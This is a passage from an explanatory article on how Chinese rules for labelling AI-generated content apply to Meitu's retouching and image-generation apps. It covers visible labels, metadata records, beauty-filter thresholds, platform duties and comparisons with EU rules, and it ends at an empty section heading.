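# Labelling AI-generated and AI-retouched images in Meitu's apps under Chinese law

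## The rules and the Meitu products they cover

Meitu is a software company in Xiamen, in south-eastern China, whose apps retouch portraits, edit video and generate pictures with artificial intelligence (AI). It was founded in 2008 and is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Chinese law requires companies that offer such services to label synthetic content. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, set out the core of this duty for services that use AI to generate or edit text, images, sound or video. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures) and the mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025 (the labelling standard) added the details on 1 September 2025. These rules provide for labelling a picture with words on the image and data inside the file, but the words are compulsory only where the picture might mislead the public.

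The rules affect a large number of pictures. Meitu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the company's apps had 282 million monthly users in June 2026, including 181 million in mainland China.

### What the apps do to a picture

Meitu's flagship app is Meitu Xiuxiu (美图秀秀), which the company's English filings call the Meitu app. It retouches photographs, beautifies portraits and now offers generative effects. Meitu's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits three of these effects, 3D Figurine, AI Group Photo and AI Snow, with helping the app top the charts in 52 countries and regions. Retouching and generation overlap in another effect, AI Flash, which Meitu told investors uses a large model to imitate the light of a real flash instead of adjusting brightness as a conventional tool does.

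BeautyCam (美颜相机) is a camera app with built-in filters, make-up and camera styles. Wink retouches video, and its Quality Restoration feature repairs blur and scratches. WHEE creates new images with AI. Meitu Design Studio (美图设计室), now called Designkit in English, makes product pictures for online shops. A merchant uploads reference photographs, fills in fields such as the product category and the gender of the model, and gets back a set of images. RoboNeo is an assistant for creating pictures and video. It first appeared in 2023, and Meitu relaunched it as a platform in July 2025.

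Most of Meitu's revenue comes from apps that start with a photograph or a video. In a speech reported in *美图18周年，吴欣鸿披露AI创新产品进展* (杨, 2026), Meitu's chairman, Wu Xinhong, grouped the products by revenue. Meitu Xiuxiu, BeautyCam and Wink each bring in more than 100 million yuan a year, while WHEE and RoboNeo belong to a group that earns between one million and some tens of millions. The typical Meitu picture is therefore likely to be an altered photograph of a real person, which is a harder case for a labelling rule than a fully generated picture.

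Both AI-generated and AI-retouched images can fall within the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 23 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in the English text held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, covers face generation, face swapping and the editing of personal attributes, as well as image generation, enhancement and restoration. The Provisions therefore apply to an AI make-up filter in BeautyCam or a repaired clip in Wink, as well as to a portrait generated in WHEE. A crop or a manual contrast adjustment seems to fall outside them, because the article concerns generative algorithms and techniques such as deep learning. A separate test determines whether words must appear on the image.

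### MiracleVision and the models from outside

Meitu's own image model is MiracleVision (奇想, Qixiang). Meitu (2023) announced it on 19 June 2023, together with WHEE and the first RoboNeo, and described the model as serving the entire product line. Version 4.0, which added video generation, followed in December. Meitu (2023) scheduled its release in the Meitu app, BeautyCam, Wink, WHEE and the design tool X-Design from January 2024. The current version, V6, came out on 17 June 2026.

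On 15 March 2024, Meitu (2024) reported that MiracleVision had registered under the interim generative AI measures, 2023 rules for generative services, and that all Meitu products gave access to it. The company did not give the registration's date or number. Readers can check the registration on the regulator's website, which has a regularly updated list of filed services and their numbers, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide by Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局).

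Meitu develops its generative model, MiracleVision, largely to retouch people, and deliberately keeps its training narrow. In its 2026 interim results, the company named relighting, make-up, hair and portrait detail as the operations it concentrates on.

Meitu's apps also use models that Meitu did not build. Its AI agents are programs that split a request into steps and pick a tool for each. According to the annual report, they choose among MiracleVision, open-source models that Meitu has fine-tuned, and other companies' models. The apps reach other companies' models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

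Outside models account for a small share of use for now. According to Meitu (2026), MiracleVision handled 96.3 per cent of the calls to the company's generative features between January and May 2026. The interim results attribute more than 96 per cent of outputs in the first half of the year to "self-developed model layers", a looser phrase that may well include adapted open-source models. Spending on outside models seems to be rising. Fees for third-party APIs were a mid-single-digit percentage of cost of sales (1.02 billion yuan) in 2025, and a mid-single-digit percentage of revenue from photo, video and design products (1.77 billion yuan) in the first half of 2026. If both descriptions are exact, Meitu spent more on other companies' models in those six months than in the whole of 2025.

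### Who owes the label

The labelling standard, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), defines a generation provider as an organisation or person that uses AI to provide the public with services that generate or synthesise text, pictures, sound, video or virtual scenes. The definition expressly includes services offered through a programmable interface, and it does not depend on who owns the model. When Meitu Design Studio sends a merchant's request to another company's model and returns the result, Meitu must therefore label it, because Meitu is offering the service.

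The wording on interfaces can also apply when Meitu supplies a model to other companies. Meitu opened a commercial API for MiracleVision in December 2023, which lets clients build the model into their own software. Meitu can then count as a generation provider for pictures that appear in a client's app, and so can the client, because it offers the service to its own users. The definition does not divide the labelling work between them. It covers only services offered to the public, so there is some room to argue about whether it applies to an interface sold to a handful of business clients.

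The Deep Synthesis Provisions draw a related distinction between the service provider and its technical supporter, the organisation that supplies technology for someone else's service. Articles 16 and 17, which contain the labelling duties, mention only the service provider. The supporter has other duties, such as managing training data and filing algorithms. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis of the regime's first ten months, groups both under "providers" and places the labelling duty on both, but the wording of the two articles favours placing it on the service provider alone.

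Distribution platforms, which are services where users publish content, such as social networks, also have duties when a picture leaves the app. They must check uploaded files for signs of AI origin and put a notice beside what they find. One company can both provide the app and run a platform. The design community Zcool joined Meitu in February 2024, and the platform duties would apply to it if its members publish AI pictures there.

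The interim generative AI measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, and OCPL treats a video generator for overseas users from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of Douyin, as not subject to the labelling rules. On that reading, versions of Meitu's apps that serve only foreign markets do not need the labels that Chinese law requires. Meitu counts 101 million monthly users in foreign markets.

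### Three marks on one picture

A user in Shanghai might ask WHEE for a portrait of a woman in falling snow and receive a realistic AI-generated picture.

Anyone looking at the portrait can read the visible label, such as the characters for "AI-generated" in a corner. The law calls this an explicit label and defines it as a mark that users can clearly perceive. The metadata label is stored in the image file's descriptive data. It records that AI made the picture, which company's service produced it and what number that company gave it. Viewers can't see this label, but a platform's software can read it when the user uploads the file. A digital watermark is also invisible, but it is a signal hidden in the image content itself. The law calls both metadata labels and digital watermarks implicit labels. In everyday speech, "watermark" often means the visible words, which causes confusion in discussions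 of these rules.

A screenshot of the portrait keeps the words in the corner unless the user crops them out. It does not keep the metadata label, which belongs to the original file. A digital watermark may survive, although strong compression can destroy it.

Despite that advantage, the watermark is the only optional mark. The Labelling Measures encourage it, and the standard permits but does not require it. Yu Yonghe, who heads the technology bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, explained why in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu accepts that watermarks are robust, but considers them too demanding for the many small and medium-sized websites that would have to handle them. The regulator chose visible labels and metadata instead, and left space in the metadata for companies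 to add their own security protection.

### How the rules build on one another

Chinese regulators introduced these duties in stages. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, required a service that discovered unlabelled synthetic content to label it before passing it on. In November 2022 the Cyberspace Administration, with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which require labelling when the content is made. Article 16 requires a provider to add a mark to whatever its users produce or edit, without interfering with their use of the service. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label for content that might confuse or mislead the public, and Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or conceal the mark or the label. The Provisions did not specify how large a conspicuous label had to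 be.

The Cyberspace Administration and six other central bodies, among them the ministries of education and of science, then published the interim generative AI measures in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August, according to the official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). They extended the labelling duty to generative AI services as a class, but they exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

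The Labelling Measures set out how to meet the general duty, including where a visible label belongs in each medium, what a metadata label must record, and what platforms, app stores and users must do. The notice introducing them, translated in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is dated 7 March 2025 and carries the names of the three bodies behind the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the National Radio and Television Administration. The labelling standard supplies the exact wording, size and data format. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued it on 28 February 2025, after the internet regulator proposed it.

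The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the interim measures are departmental rules, which ministries issue under national statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Yu classes the newer Labelling Measures as a "normative document", which ranks lower, and describes the system as "1+1+N", meaning one normative document, one mandatory standard and a number of practical guides. The Labelling Measures depend on other rules, as the English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) shows. Article 4 takes its list of services that need a visible label from Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and Article 5 bases the metadata label on Article 16 of those Provisions. Article 11 requires providers to follow mandatory national standards, and Article 13 leaves penalties to existing laws and rules. If Meitu left a required label off a picture, it would therefore breach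 both the 2023 Provisions and the 2025 Measures.

### Labels as part of the filing

Article 12 of the Labelling Measures requires providers to submit materials on how they label synthetic content when they file an algorithm with the regulator or undergo a safety assessment. Both procedures were already required. The regulator can therefore review a company's labelling method without first finding an incorrectly labelled image.

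The filing duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) point out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that technical supporters must file too. 广州市工业和信息化局 describes the steps. For an algorithm, the provider submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a safety self-assessment and a summary for publication within ten working days of launch. A generative model needs its own filing, which goes from the provincial internet office to the national one. Services that only call an already filed model through an API have a separate registration. A Meitu feature that relied entirely on another company's filed model could need that registration if it met the public-opinion condition.

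MiracleVision was registered by March 2024, about a year and a half before Article 12 took effect, so the article cannot have applied to that filing, though it does apply to later filings and assessments. Article 20 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires a new safety assessment for new functions that can influence public opinion. Meitu has released many functions since September 2025, but Meitu did not mention a new filing when it announced V6.

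The Deep Synthesis Provisions require app stores to check a service's filings and safety assessments. Since September 2025, stores must also check its labelling materials before they list an app with generative features. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023 and told developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China.

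## Beauty filters, synthetic faces and the test for a visible label

Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a picture needs a visible label if an app made or changed it with certain techniques, the service is one of the listed types, and the result could mislead the public. A realistic generated portrait meets all three conditions. A retouched selfie meets the first if a neural network did the retouching, but whether it meets the other two is arguable, and none of the rules sets a threshold for beauty filters.

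### From technique to label

Article 23 defines deep synthesis by the technique used, not by the size of the change. The same slimmer jaw is therefore deep synthesis if a neural network redraws it, but probably not if the user drags the outline inwards with a conventional warping tool. Most users cannot tell which method the app uses. The article's official Chinese text introduces its examples with "including but not limited to", so a new editing tool can qualify even if it is not listed.

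According to 网易智能's *美图秀秀上线Smart模式，AI自动推荐修图工具* (2026), Meitu Xiuxiu's new Smart mode detects the face, its features and the body in a photograph and recommends editing tools to match. The recommendation alone would not seem to make the picture deep synthesis, because it does not change the image, but the tool the user then applies might.

Article 17 lists the services that may need a visible label. These are services that imitate human writing or conversation, produce synthetic voices, generate or edit images and video of people, or create immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly changes content. The item on people covers face generation, face replacement, face manipulation, posture manipulation, and editing services that significantly change the features of personal identity.

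The English translations of this item can mislead. AGORA's version refers to images of "virtual persons", but the Chinese says only "persons" (人物), so a synthetic portrait of a real user counts. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, also an unofficial translation, adds "personal attribute editing" to the item and omits the condition that the edit must significantly change someone's identity. With that wording, the item would cover almost every AI beauty filter. In the Chinese text, attribute editing appears only in Article 23, among the techniques that count as deep synthesis. Its absence from Article 17 is probably the best textual evidence that the regulators did not want a visible label on every retouched face, but it isn't conclusive, because the item's examples end with 等 ("and the like").

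A listed service needs the label only where it might cause the public to be confused or mistaken. The Provisions do not define confusion, but because they refer to the public, the test covers strangers who don't know that a woman has slimmed her face in BeautyCam, even though she knows it herself. It is less clear what viewers must be wrong about. They might take a synthetic image for a photograph, or a real photograph for an accurate record of her face. Meitu also has to make this judgment when the app produces the file, before anyone knows whether the user will send it to a friend or put it in an advertisement.

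For deep synthesis services outside the list, Article 17 requires only that the provider offer a function for adding a conspicuous label and tell users that they may use it. Because the list already includes services that significantly change content, this rule mainly concerns light edits. It may also apply to a listed service whose output could not mislead anyone, but the wording is unclear. The separate duty to mark the file's metadata applies regardless of the risk of confusion.

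Annex B of the labelling standard lists typical situations for a visible label. It repeats the Article 17 list, including the editing services, and adds text-to-image generation, video generation and music. The annex is informative, meaning it illustrates the standard but isn't binding, and all its examples are subject to the condition that the content might confuse the public. Text-to-image services are therefore a typical case for the label, but a picture doesn't need one merely because it came from a prompt. The annex does not mention beauty filters.

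### Five pictures

The Provisions probably do not cover a simple blur that smooths the skin in a selfie. They do cover an AI tool that repaints the skin, as image enhancement or attribute editing. But evening out skin tone hardly changes who the person appears to be, so the most natural reading is that Meitu must offer a label and the user may decline it. The law is fairly clear for modest smoothing, but removing a large birthmark or a scar is a harder case because people may recognise someone by it.

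Reshaping the jaw and eyes is the least clear of the five cases. The Provisions don't define "face manipulation", which could mean any change to the shape of a face, or control of its expression and movement, as when software makes a portrait talk. The wording of the item is also ambiguous. It could cover all face manipulation, or only manipulation that generates a picture of a person or significantly alters someone's identity. Annex B lists face generation and replacement in one entry and face and posture manipulation in another, but repeats the words about significant changes of identity in both, which slightly favours the narrower reading. Under that reading, a reshaped face would need a compulsory label if the person's colleagues no longer recognised it, but not if the jaw had only been slightly adjusted.

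The rules don't set a measurable point at which a retouched face becomes a synthetic one, and small edits add up. 网易智能 reports that in Smart mode, tapping the mouth brings up tools for lip shape, lip make-up and removing lip lines, and that the app can also suggest plumping the face or beautifying it in one step. Each tool might leave the person recognisable when used alone. Article 17 classifies services but does not specify whether to judge each tool, its strongest setting or the finished picture. Judging the finished picture fits the purpose of labelling best, because that is what the public sees, but Meitu would have to track the whole editing session or compare the result with the original.

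For edits to clothes and hair, the catch-all item matters more than the item on faces. Clothes are not part of anyone's biometric identity, but an AI tool that replaces a T-shirt with a police uniform significantly changes the content of the picture and could seriously mislead people about its subject, so the picture should carry a label. A picture with only a recoloured jacket probably doesn't need one. Hair is closer to the face because a new style can make someone harder to recognise, though friends usually still can. The legal test in these cases is whether the content has "significantly" changed, but the law doesn't explain how to apply it.

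A studio portrait made from selfies is much easier to classify. The user uploads several pictures, and the app generates a new one of the same person sitting under professional lights in a suit. This needs a visible label because the app is generating an image of a person, and a realistic result can make viewers believe in a photo session that never happened. A good likeness makes that mistake more likely, so the label is needed even though the face is the user's own. If the app turned the selfies into an obvious cartoon, viewers would probably not be confused, and it would be doubtful whether a visible label was compulsory.

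The same applies to a picture made from a text prompt. The WHEE portrait of a woman in falling snow looks like a photograph of a real person, but she does not exist. It therefore falls under face generation as well as the text-to-image example in Annex B, and the law clearly requires the label. The requirement is less certain for a watercolour dragon from the same service, because viewers will not take the dragon for real, though they may well believe that a human painted it. Article 17 refers to alerting the public to deep synthesis, which gives some support to labelling the dragon too. A provider can avoid deciding case by case by labelling everything its text-to-image tool produces.

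### "Edited" and "synthesised"

A change in wording between the 2023 and 2025 rules also makes retouched photographs harder to classify. Articles 16 and 17 of the 2023 Deep Synthesis Provisions concern content that a service has "generated or edited". Article 3 of the 2025 Labelling Measures defines its subject as information that AI has "generated" or "synthesised" (生成、合成), without mentioning editing. A company could argue that a retouched photograph is still a photograph and so falls outside the 2025 rules.

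The argument is somewhat persuasive for light retouching but weak for edits on the Article 17 list. That list, which the Measures use for their own visible label, expressly includes editing services, and Annex B includes them too. The Provisions also treat editing as part of synthesis. Article 23 defines deep synthesis by its "generation and synthesis" algorithms and gives attribute editing and image restoration as examples. Neither an official statement on the Measures, carried by zgm.cn, nor Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) suggests that the regulators meant to exempt edited pictures from a duty that already applied.

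Even if the narrow reading were right, Meitu would gain little from it. The Deep Synthesis Provisions remain in force, and their Article 17 would still require a conspicuous label on a confusing identity-altering edit. Meitu would just no longer have to follow the more detailed 2025 specification of how that label should look.

No official answer or legal commentary appears to settle whether ordinary beauty filters require a visible label. The regulators could settle it by publishing a few worked examples, such as a smoothed cheek and a narrowed jaw. Until then, a company has to rely on the words "significantly change", and two careful lawyers could give it different advice about the same filter slider.

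### Where Europe draws the line

The European Union splits labelling duties between the providers of AI systems and the deployers who use them. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must add machine-readable marks and deployers must tell people about deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Sekwenz (2026) notes in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act. A private person in Paris who posts a heavily reshaped selfie therefore doesn't have to give viewers a deepfake notice, whereas in Shanghai the company behind the app may have to put one on the picture.

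The Act is also more lenient about the invisible mark. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, the marking duty excludes systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) likewise interprets the Commission's guidelines as covering manipulation once it goes beyond "standard editing". Friedman's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) gives cropping and colour correction as examples of edits that do not count as AI generation, and composite pictures and the addition or removal of elements as examples that do. Article 16 of the Chinese Provisions has no such exception for small edits.

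A reshaped jaw falls between these examples, since nothing has been added to or removed from the photograph. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*, which discusses the draft guidelines, expects a case-by-case assessment in which changes to meaning or context weigh more heavily. Sekwenz lists beauty filters, face-swapping and extended backgrounds as borderline cases, and argues that the use of AI matters less than whether it materially changes what the content communicates. On that approach, smoothing skin could be important in an advertisement for face cream but trivial in a holiday picture.

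The March 2026 draft of the European code of practice, which Sekwenz studied, has separate icons for "AI generated" and "AI modified" content, whereas the Chinese standard has no separate wording for modified photographs. Under YouTube's own rules, set out in Google's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, creators must disclose content that seems realistic and has been "meaningfully altered or synthetically generated", whatever technique was used. Google's examples, none of which clearly covers a slimmed face, are a real person appearing to do or say something they did not, altered footage of a real event or place, and a realistic scene that never occurred.

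### Impersonation and trust in photographs

The most serious concern about synthetic faces is that someone will use them to impersonate a real person. In October 2026 the actress Wu Yue (吴越) protested that an online account had cloned her face and voice to sell skincare products. *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026), on the state broadcaster's website 央视网, reported that the shop had sold 16,492 units, with estimated takings of more than 1.3 million yuan. The platform banned the account permanently after Wu complained in public.

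The video already carried a notice that it contained AI-generated content. 央视网 found such notices on several recent videos suspected of infringing someone's rights, and said the label had become a "shield" for their makers. Buyers may not have noticed the words, or may have assumed that AI had only touched up a genuine endorsement. "Contains AI-generated content" could refer to a brightened background or an invented person. Viewers can learn from a visible label that the scene wasn't filmed, but not whether Wu agreed to appear in it.

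Judges at Beijing's Haidian district court reviewed published judgments from January 2024 to June 2026 and found that nearly 80 per cent of the AI-related cases were disputes over portrait rights, according to the same report. Most of the victims were public figures such as models, actors and influencers. Because the review covers only published judgments and ordinary people are less likely to sue, it is weak evidence of how often their portrait rights are infringed.

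Synthetic faces can also make people doubt genuine pictures. Wen Zhengrong (温峥嵘), another actress whose impersonators kept returning, said publicly that it had become hard to prove "I am me". Sekwenz warns that politicians may dismiss authentic content as AI-generated. Labelling synthetic images helps against this only if viewers can infer something from a missing label, and they cannot safely do so while people can crop labels out or use tools that never add them.

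### Editing someone else's face

A user who retouches a group photograph also edits other people's faces. Under Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which is separate from the labelling rules, a company that offers functions for editing faces, voices or other biometric information must prompt users to notify the person whose information they are editing and to obtain that person's separate consent, as the law requires. Separate consent means agreement to this particular use, so a general acceptance of terms would not be enough. The duty also covers technical supporters, so it can apply to Meitu when it supplies a face-editing model for someone else's service.

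Digital Policy Alert translates Article 14 as applying to "significant editing functions", but the Chinese text contains no such limit, so the article can apply to an edit too slight to need a visible label. If a user enlarges a friend's eyes, Meitu may not need to label the picture visibly, but it should still have prompted the user to ask the friend for permission. However, the article requires only a prompt, which is easy to dismiss. It does not require Meitu to check that the friend agreed.

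China's Supreme People's Court has since addressed the more serious cases. *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test* (Bhatia, 2026), a post on a deepfake-detection vendor's blog, reports that an opinion of 7 September 2026 treats a recognisable AI-generated replica of a real person, made without consent, as an infringement of personality rights. Being easier to recognise in a synthetic picture therefore strengthens a person's claim in court, although it weakens the case for a label under the part of Article 17 that covers identity-altering edits. In either case, a label would not make up for the missing consent.

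### Body image

Critics of beauty filters also worry about how retouched faces affect the people who see them and the people who make them. Someone who compares herself with narrowed jaws and poreless skin all day may come to dislike her own face. The app's user makes a more direct comparison, between her photograph and a corrected version of it. Smart mode adds to this concern because the app can suggest a fuller face or a one-tap beautification before she has asked for either.

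A visible label could help if viewers compare themselves less with faces they know to be altered. It could also fail, because people may still wish to look like a picture they know is retouched, and the label might even draw attention to the features someone thought needed correcting. Testing this requires an experiment that shows randomly assigned groups the same retouched portraits, either with or without a disclaimer, and measures how satisfied people are with their own appearance before and after. Surveys showing that people want labels, or evidence that labels help them spot retouching, would not answer the question.

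Judging by their stated aims, the Chinese labelling rules were not written to address this harm. The official statement carried by zgm.cn lists the problems as the spread of false information and damage to the online environment, and the test in Article 17 is confusion. A retouched face can make someone unhappy without confusing anyone. A label also gives the user at the editing screen no new information, because she has already seen both versions of her face and knows which one is real.

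### Whether ordinary retouching should carry a label

Opponents of labelling ordinary retouching can point to the text, which omits attribute editing from the Article 17 list and requires a label only for significant changes. They can also argue that if every retouched face carried the same label as an invented person, viewers would soon stop reading it. The European Commission (2026) warns of a similar risk, habituation or "banner blindness", in its guidance on chatbot notices. The Chinese wording would also mislead viewers, because an "AI-generated" label on a lightly retouched holiday photograph would suggest that the scene was invented.

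Over-labelling has happened with other kinds of warning. Sekwenz cites an analysis of COVID-19 labels on TikTok in which 37.3 per cent of the videos examined carried a warning despite containing benign information, while 7.7 per cent were harmful or misleading and carried none. Those labels concerned health information, not retouching, but they show that a broad labelling system can flag harmless content and still miss some of the content it was meant to label.

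The argument for labelling is that viewers who know people retouch selfies still cannot tell which selfie has an altered jaw, or how much it was altered. That may not matter among friends, who know the face, but it matters more to a stranger arranging to meet someone from a dating app, or to a customer looking at photos of a skin cream's results. A series of small AI edits can also change a face as much as a single dramatic one, so an exemption for "ordinary" retouching could leave large changes unlabelled.

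The text suggests that users may choose whether to label light smoothing, but that a face edited until it is hard to recognise should be labelled. For edits between these two, how the picture will be used is often a better guide than how heavily it was edited, but Meitu seldom knows the use when it exports the file. A seller who smooths a model's skin to advertise face cream does know, and Article 17 gives that seller a button for adding a label. However, it doesn't require the seller to use the button if the edit is too slight to fall on the list.

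## Putting the label on the picture and in the file

When a user exports the WHEE portrait of a woman in falling snow, Meitu has to put words on the picture and a record in the file. Suppose the picture is 1080 pixels wide and 1440 pixels high.

### The words in the corner

Clause 5.2 of the labelling standard requires the visible label on a picture to be text, so an icon or a logo is not enough. The text must contain "AI" or "人工智能" (artificial intelligence), together with "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesised) or both. It must be at an edge or in a corner, in a legible typeface, and its height must be at least 5 per cent of the picture's shortest side. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates these rules with "should", but the Chinese word (应) makes them compulsory.

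The shortest side of the snow portrait is 1080 pixels, so the text must be at least 54 pixels high. A Chinese character is about as wide as it is high, and "AI" is roughly as wide as one character. "AI生成" is therefore about 162 pixels wide, or 15 per cent of the picture's width. The eight characters of "人工智能生成合成" need about 432 pixels, or 40 per cent. The standard's example shows the longer wording in the bottom right corner, but it is not binding, and the shorter wording also complies.

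In a head-and-shoulders picture, the short label covers a patch of background or part of a shoulder, while the long one reaches almost to the middle of the picture. In a close-up selfie, the long label may run across the neck or chin. A company whose users care how they look therefore has a reason to choose the short label.

Because the minimum is a percentage, the label grows with the picture and looks the same size on a screen. A phone photograph of 3024 by 4032 pixels needs text 152 pixels high. An earlier draft guide, described in Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), would have accepted a label covering 0.3 per cent of the screen, or text only 20 pixels high, which would be almost unreadable on that photograph.

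Shrinking a whole picture keeps its label in proportion, but placing the picture inside a larger one makes the label smaller relative to the full image. Two of the snow portraits side by side make an image of 2160 by 1440 pixels, which needs text 72 pixels high. An app that exports such a collage would have to add a new, larger label.

The wording rules suit generated pictures better than retouched ones. The label "AI修图" (AI-retouched) would fail because it contains neither "生成" nor "合成". "AI合成" passes, and it describes an altered photograph slightly better than "AI生成". The standard does not forbid extra words, so Meitu could write "AI合成修图" to tell viewers that the picture began as a photograph, though this label would take up about a quarter of the picture's width.

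The standard requires labels on text to have a legible typeface and colour, but for labels on pictures it mentions only the typeface. Pale grey letters on a picture of falling snow could therefore satisfy clause 5.2, but they would probably still breach Article 4 of the Labelling Measures, which requires the label on a picture to be conspicuous.

Article 4 also requires the label to be in any file that a user downloads, copies or exports, so a notice on WHEE's editing screen is not enough by itself. If a Wink video needs a label, the label must meet the same rules on wording and size, appear on the opening frame and stay on screen for at least two seconds.

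### The record in the file

Annex E of the standard sets out the metadata label that Article 5 of the Labelling Measures requires. It is a line of text with seven fields, under the heading "AIGC" (AI-generated content). With invented values, and line breaks added for reading, the record for the snow portrait could look like this:

```
{"AIGC":{
"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"MEITU-DEMO",
"ProduceID":"WHEE-000417",
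"ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"MEITU-DEMO",
"PropagateID":"WHEE-000417",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is AI-generated (1), may be (2) or is suspected to be (3) |
| ContentProducer | The name or code of the generation provider |
| ProduceID | The generation provider's unique number for this picture |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the generation provider, such as a signature |
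| ContentPropagator | The name or code of the distribution platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this picture |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

When Meitu exports the picture, no platform has handled it yet, so Meitu also enters its own name and number in the platform's fields. The values should consist mainly of ordinary Latin letters, digits and symbols, so a code is more practical than the name 美图. Official rules for such codes date from March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025).

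Meitu knows that its own service made the portrait, so it should enter 1 under "Label". The values 2 and 3 are for cases with weaker evidence. There is no separate value for an edited photograph, so a selfie with AI-smoothed skin and the invented woman in the snow would both get a 1. None of the other fields describes what the AI changed.

A file may contain only one such record, so a platform that receives the portrait has to update the existing record instead of adding a second. A single record is easy for software to read, but it leaves no room for the image's history. If someone generates a portrait with another company's app and then retouches it in BeautyCam, the standard does not specify whether Meitu should keep the first company's name or replace it. The international C2PA format is more detailed and can record whether, where and how someone edited a file, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues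 (2026) explain in Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication*.

On 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect, TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, adopted a guide to where the record goes in an image file. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025) reports that the guide covers JPEG, PNG, HEIC, WebP, TIFF and GIF files, each of which stores the record in a different part of its structure. An app that converts a HEIC picture to JPEG therefore has to transfer the record to the new file.

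Ordinary metadata is easy to edit, as Young and colleagues point out, but the first reserved field offers some protection. Meitu can store a digital signature there, computed from the record with a secret key, so that a platform can check whether anyone has changed the record since. A signature over the record alone would not prove that the record belongs to a particular picture. A second TC260 guide addresses this by tying the record to the picture with a value computed from the image, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025). Both protections are optional, and neither helps if the whole record is missing.

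### On a distribution platform

When the user posts the portrait on a Chinese social network, Article 6 of the Labelling Measures requires the platform to first check for the metadata label. If the label identifies the picture as AI-generated, the platform must put a conspicuous notice beside it confirming this. If there is no metadata label but the user declares that AI made the picture, the platform uses the notice to tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it describes the picture in the notice as suspected AI content. In all three cases, the platform adds its own name or code and its own number to the metadata. The three notices correspond to the values 1, 2 and 3 under "Label".

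This order of evidence has some odd results. If a user says that AI made a picture, the platform labels it only as something that "may be" AI-generated, although the user is the person most likely to know. If the snow portrait arrives without its record and the user stays silent, the platform may call it "suspected" AI content even though "AI-generated" is written in its corner.

The consequences are greater for retouched photographs. Meitu can probably leave the visible label off a lightly smoothed selfie, but it still has to add the metadata label. A platform that finds a 1 in the metadata must then tell the public, in a label next to the selfie, that it is AI-generated, which suggests far more than smoother skin. A fourth value for edited photographs would avoid this.

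### A copy without the words

A merchant who makes a product image in Meitu Design Studio may want a clean copy to fit into a page layout, with the label placed there instead. Article 9 allows but does not require Meitu to supply a copy without a visible label if the user asks for one. Meitu must first set out the user's labelling duty and responsibility in the user agreement, and it must keep logs, including information about who received the copy, for at least six months.

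The exception covers only the visible label. Article 5 has no such exception, so the AIGC record stays in the file, and a platform that reads it must still show its notice. The user also becomes responsible for labelling and, according to the official statement carried by zgm.cn, must declare the picture's AI origin and add a visible label before publishing it.

Article 9 does not define "request". A merchant who asks for a clean copy of one file has clearly made one. A single request that covers every later export, such as a change of setting, is more doubtful, because the exception could then apply so widely that the labelling rule would have little effect.

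The six-month minimum is also rather short. If a merchant obtains a clean copy on 5 December 2026 and publishes it unlabelled the following July, Meitu may already have lawfully deleted the log. The article does not expressly require the log to include the picture's ProduceID, although that number would be the easiest way to connect a published picture with a request.

### When the record does not arrive

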